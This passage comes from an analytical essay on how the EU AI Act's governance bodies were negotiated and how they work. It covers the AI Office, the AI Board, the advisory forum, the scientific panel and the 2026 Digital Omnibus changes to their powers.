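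The disagreement also affected Article 16, which would require providers to prove their compliance when a national authority asked. The negotiators put the word "supervisory" in brackets because they had not yet agreed which authority could make the request. Parliament wanted one lead supervisory authority in each country, but the Council had dropped that requirement. The second trilogue, planned for 18 July, had other subjects on its agenda.

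The Presidency's note is an official record, but the evidence on the autumn talks about governance comes mainly from the press and from lawyers following the negotiations. In *A Deeper Look into the EU AI Act Trilogues*, Waem and Demircan (2023) wrote that in mid-November the two sides still held their original positions, and that none of the institutions wanted the EU itself to enforce the whole Act.

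By 21 November, a compromise text included both an AI Office and a Board, according to *European Parliament tackles governance angle of proposed AI Act* (2023), in which IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, briefly summarises a Euractiv report. The Office would oversee enforcement, with EU countries carrying out its tasks, and the Board would make sure that those countries applied the law consistently. The summary does not mention whether the Office would be independent.

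### How general-purpose AI models created a case for the Commission

Neither the Council nor Parliament had proposed a central enforcer for rules on general-purpose AI models. The Council had left the details to a later implementing act, and the AI Office Parliament proposed would have monitored foundation models but could not have ordered changes to them.

In the autumn the negotiators discussed stricter duties for the most capable models, which meant that someone had to decide which models those were. Waem and Demircan describe a proposal from the Council side with separate rules for three groups:

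- Developers of all foundation models would document what their models could do and summarise how they had trained them.
- Developers of "high-impact" models would also have to accept audits and adversarial testing, assess risks and report incidents.
- Providers of general-purpose AI systems would have duties when they licensed them to companies that might put them to high-risk uses.

The Commission would designate the high-impact models within 18 months of the Act's entry into force, in consultation with the AI Office. The consultation suggests that the negotiators still thought of the Office as separate from the Commission, which would have little need to consult a part of itself.

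National enforcement works badly for this kind of rule. If 27 authorities each decided whether a model was high-impact, its developer could face audits in France but not in Ireland. Parliament's co-rapporteur Dragoș Tudorache, whom Waem and Demircan quote, argued that "no Member State alone would be able to properly handle big companies".

These are reasons for having one enforcer, but it did not have to be the Commission. Parliament's AI Office could have done the job if the legislators had given it the powers and the money. The Commission's advantage was probably that it could start sooner than a new body, because it already had staff working on AI and was enforcing the Digital Services Act against the largest online platforms. This is an inference, as there is no public record of the negotiators making this argument.

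The case for a central enforcer also depended on having binding rules to enforce. According to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*, France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of rules for foundation models, with no sanctions at first. That would have left a central enforcer with little to do. The Commission drafted a compromise between their demand and the Spanish Presidency's graduated rules. The compromise included codes only as a supplement to binding obligations.

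### The final trilogue

The last round began on 6 December with a 22-hour session, in which the negotiators provisionally settled the rules on foundation models. On 8 December, while they were still arguing about police use of facial recognition, Agence Europe reported that they had also struck a balance on the AI Office "for the time being". The Office would come under the Commission, perhaps with its own budget line, and a group of experts would advise on implementation and warn of risks.

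The same report said that national authorities would make up the Office, but under the final Act the member states' representatives sit on the Board. The reporter may have confused the two bodies, or the negotiators may have changed the plan in the last hours.

Negotiators reached agreement in December 2023 after about 37 hours of talks. In *Statement by Commissioner Breton*, Thierry Breton (2023), the commissioner in charge of the AI Act, described transparency requirements for all general-purpose models and stronger ones for models with systemic impacts. He said national authorities would carry out market surveillance and a new AI Office would be "established in my services in the European Commission".

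The Office's placement in the Commission is documented, but neither Breton nor the press accounts identify who first suggested moving it there or what Parliament's negotiators received for giving up the Office's independence.

### What Articles 64 to 68 kept from the general approach

The final Act covers the AI Office in Article 64, the Board in Articles 65 and 66, an advisory forum in Article 67 and a scientific panel in Article 68. The table compares these provisions with the Council's general approach of December 2022.

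| | General approach (2022) | Final Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One representative per member state, for three years, renewable once | The same |
| Chair | One of the representatives | The same |
| EDPS | Observer | The same |
| Rules of procedure | Two-thirds of the representatives adopt them | The same |
| Commission's place | The Commission attends without a vote | The AI Office attends without a vote |
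| Meetings and agenda | The Commission convenes meetings at the chair's request, prepares the agenda and gives support | The AI Office does this as the Board's secretariat |
| National enforcers | Two standing subgroups | The same |
| Outside interests | A standing subgroup of the Board | A separate advisory forum |
| Technical experts | A pool, which the Commission must provide if the Board asks | A scientific panel, which the Commission must set up |

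The governments kept nearly everything they had written about the Board's composition. Each can still give its seat to a ministry official, under a recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 66*. The change from "Commission" to "AI Office" in the clauses on attendance and agendas makes almost no legal difference, because the Act defines the Office as part of the Commission.

The Board's tasks remain advisory too. Article 66 (Future of Life Institute, *Article 66*) lists things that the Board "may" do, as the Council's text did. The Board can support joint activities by market surveillance authorities only with their agreement. An addition reflecting the autumn's dispute lets the Board advise on how to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, although the Commission enforces them.

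Parliament proposed the advisory forum and the rule that its membership must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Under the final text (Springlex, *Article 67 Advisory forum*, 2024), the Commission appoints the members, although Parliament had wanted the national supervisory authorities to do so. The forum advises both the Board and the Commission, so the Board gets outside advice from a body it does not control.

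The scientific panel developed from the pool of experts. The Commission selects its members for their expertise and their independence from AI providers. They support enforcement, especially for general-purpose models, and can alert the Commission that a model may pose a systemic risk. National authorities can also call on them, but may have to pay a fee. The article on this access was still titled "Access to the Pool of Experts by the Member States" in Algolia's *Title-Vi-Governances*, an unofficial copy of the provisional agreement.

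That copy also shows that Parliament partly succeeded on independence. National authorities must exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but this duty does not apply to the people whom governments send to the Board.

### Why the AI Office is part of the Commission

Article 3(47) defines the AI Office as the Commission's "function" of contributing to the implementation and supervision of AI rules. The definition, which is attached to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, also says that references to the Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission". The Commission therefore holds any power the Act gives the Office, and would keep it even if a reorganisation abolished the Office. Because the Office has no legal personality, a company that wants to challenge one of its decisions has to sue the Commission.

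The Commission created the AI Office by its own decision on 24 January 2024, while Parliament and the Council were still examining the provisional agreement on the Act, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act*. It needed no legislation to set up a service of its own. Article 64 of the *EU AI Act* only requires the Commission to develop the EU's expertise in AI "through the AI Office", and the member states to facilitate the Office's work. The legislators therefore decided what the Office has to do, but left its internal structure to the Commission.

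The member states' ambassadors approved the agreement unanimously on 2 February. France then offered to host part of the Office. Its finance ministry told Agence Europe (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*) that wherever the Office was located, "since it is a service and not an agency", France intended to be closely involved in its work. The ministry probably meant that a service's location matters less than an agency's. The distinction also disadvantages France, because governments usually sit on the management boards of EU agencies but have no such seat in a Commission department. France has one vote on the Board, which can only advise.

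On 13 March 2024 the European Parliament adopted the agreed text as its formal position, replacing its June 2023 amendments, including those that would have created the independent Office.

### The hiring-software opinion under the 2024 Act

The authorities that want to warn against the weak standard for hiring software are in almost the same position as under the general approach. The main obstacle is still that governments can instruct their representatives to vote against the warning. The Commission runs the secretariat and supports the standard, so the authorities would do better to draft the opinion in a sub-group. They could invite members of the advisory forum as observers, which might bring in discrimination experts but also employer representatives.

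The Commission can disregard the opinion even if the Board adopts it. If the Board rejects it, a national authority can still publish the warning as its own guidance, because Article 70 lets national authorities advise on the Act, taking the Board's and the Commission's guidance into account "as appropriate". The authority can also act against a product that breaks the rules. If another country objects to a national ban, the Commission decides the dispute and the Board has no vote.

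### How scholars assess the division of roles

The main criticism of the Board in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act* (Novelli, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) is that, unlike the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), it cannot revise a national authority's decision or settle a dispute with binding force. The paper cites the Irish data protection authority, whose contested rulings on large technology companies made the EDPB's power important, and warns that some countries may interpret the AI Act just as idiosyncratically. In its most serious example, a government that is dismantling democratic safeguards uses remote biometric identification against protesters, and no European body can correct a national authority that goes along with it.

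The danger is real, but the current Board would be a poor judge of such a case. Its members represent governments, which may hesitate to condemn one another's policing when their own might be judged next. The EDPB can decide disputes more credibly because its members come from independent authorities. Giving the AI Board binding powers without changing who sits on it would probably produce diplomatic bargains instead of consistent law.

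Novelli and colleagues see good reasons to keep the Board and the AI Office apart, since the Board gives member states political representation and the Office carries out the Commission's decisions. They are less convinced that the advisory forum and the scientific panel should be separate, and recommend merging them so that every institution receives technical and social advice together. One argument against a merger is that the forum includes companies with a commercial interest in the outcome, while the panel's experts must be independent of AI providers. They suggest subcommittees to preserve specialised expertise, but these would not by themselves keep the experts independent of industry.

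They question how autonomous the Office is. It is part of the Commission's digital department, whose management plan guides the Office's priorities and resources. The Act requires national authorities to have adequate staff and money, but its 2024 version had no such requirement for the Office. Outsiders may also find it hard to trace how the Office influenced a Commission decision, because the Commission can withhold documents to protect commercial interests.

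One remedy they propose is to turn the Office into a decentralised agency with its own legal identity, like the European Medicines Agency. Parliament wanted something similar in 2023, but the proposed agency would have stronger powers, including the power to make binding decisions. They acknowledge that such an agency could drift away from EU policy or become isolated from the other institutions. Waem and Demircan had also favoured more centralised enforcement than under the GDPR, arguing that companies need legal certainty, but that argument supports an agency and the Commission equally.

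### The Board in practice

The Board first met on 10 September 2024, almost eleven months before the chapter that establishes it began to apply. The European Commission lists ten meetings on its page about the Board, the latest dated 18 November 2026. Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and the EDPS attend as observers.

A member state chairs the meetings, as the Council wanted, though the Commission's page does not name the country. Article 65 leaves the chair's selection and length of term to the rules of procedure, so the representatives could rotate the chair with the Council Presidency every six months or elect someone for longer. Rotation would avoid contested elections, but a chair who served for only two meetings would depend heavily on the secretariat.

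The Board's published output is mostly technical. A sub-group on standards has prepared three papers, including one on where national delegations see a need for more or clearer standards. Another sub-group worked with medical device regulators on how the AI Act and the medical device rules apply together. The Board has also found two voluntary codes of practice adequate, one for general-purpose AI models and one for labelling AI-generated content. Companies can use these codes to show that they comply with the Act.

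### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 Parliament and the Council amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. It left the Board's composition alone. Article 65 in the Commission's consolidated text carries no amendments, and the Omnibus does not touch Articles 66 to 68 either. The changes for the Board are in other articles, whose new wording appears in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026):

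- **AI literacy (Article 4):** The Board "shall adopt recommendations" to help the Commission and member states promote knowledge of AI. This is a duty, whereas Article 66 mostly lists options.
- **Codes of practice (Articles 50 and 56):** The Commission assesses whether codes are adequate, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board". For general-purpose models, the 2024 text had given this assessment to the Commission and the Board together.
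- **Monitoring after sale (Article 72):** The Commission must take the same account of the Board's opinion when it writes guidance on how providers should monitor their high-risk systems.
- **Regulatory sandboxes (Article 57):** The EDPS and the AI Office join national authorities in coordinating their sandboxes through the Board.
- **Guidelines (Article 96):** The Commission must involve the Board when it issues guidelines on applying the Act.

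The Board gained a stronger right to be heard on guidelines and monitoring, but lost its equal role in assessing the codes for general-purpose models. It had approved both existing codes before the change. The duty to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion probably obliges the Commission to consider it seriously and explain any departure from it, but the Commission decides. Governments also gave up some formal control over the monitoring template. The 2024 Act required the Commission to adopt the template through an implementing act, on which national representatives vote in committee. Under the Omnibus, the template is voluntary and governments only give an opinion through the Board.

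The Commission's AI Office gained much more. The 2024 Act already let it supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model, as Mishcon de Reya's copy of the original Article 75 shows. The Omnibus gave the Office sole power to supervise these systems, and extended that power to cases where the model and system come from different companies in the same group and to AI systems that form part of very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in several areas, including critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and regulated products such as medical devices. The new regime has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

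Under the new Articles 75a to 75d, the Office can enter business premises, demand access to AI systems, make a company's commitments binding and impose fines. It can also impose penalties on companies that do not comply, of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay. In 2022 the governments had declined to give the Commission direct powers of investigation even in exceptional circumstances. The Office must notify the relevant national authority before it restricts a system in that country's market, but these articles do not require it to consult the Board. The Omnibus also entitles the Office to "adequate resources", though only within the ordinary EU budget procedure.

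This partly addresses the worry about the Irish precedent, because a large technology company's home authority can no longer delay a case that belongs to the AI Office. It does little about biometric surveillance, because the Office has exclusive competence over an organisation that uses an AI system only if that organisation belongs to the same group as the provider. A police force that buys facial recognition software therefore stays under national supervision.

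The outcome for the hiring software now depends on who built the model. If a company sells a screening tool based on its own general-purpose model, or builds a screening tool into a very large platform such as LinkedIn, a national authority that suspects discrimination cannot ban it. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the Office has four months to announce whether it will act or explain why not. The authority would be asking the institution that supports the disputed standard to act against a company that follows it. If a smaller firm builds its tool on another company's model, the national authority keeps its own powers. In either case, the Omnibus postponed the high-risk requirements for hiring software until 2 December 2027.
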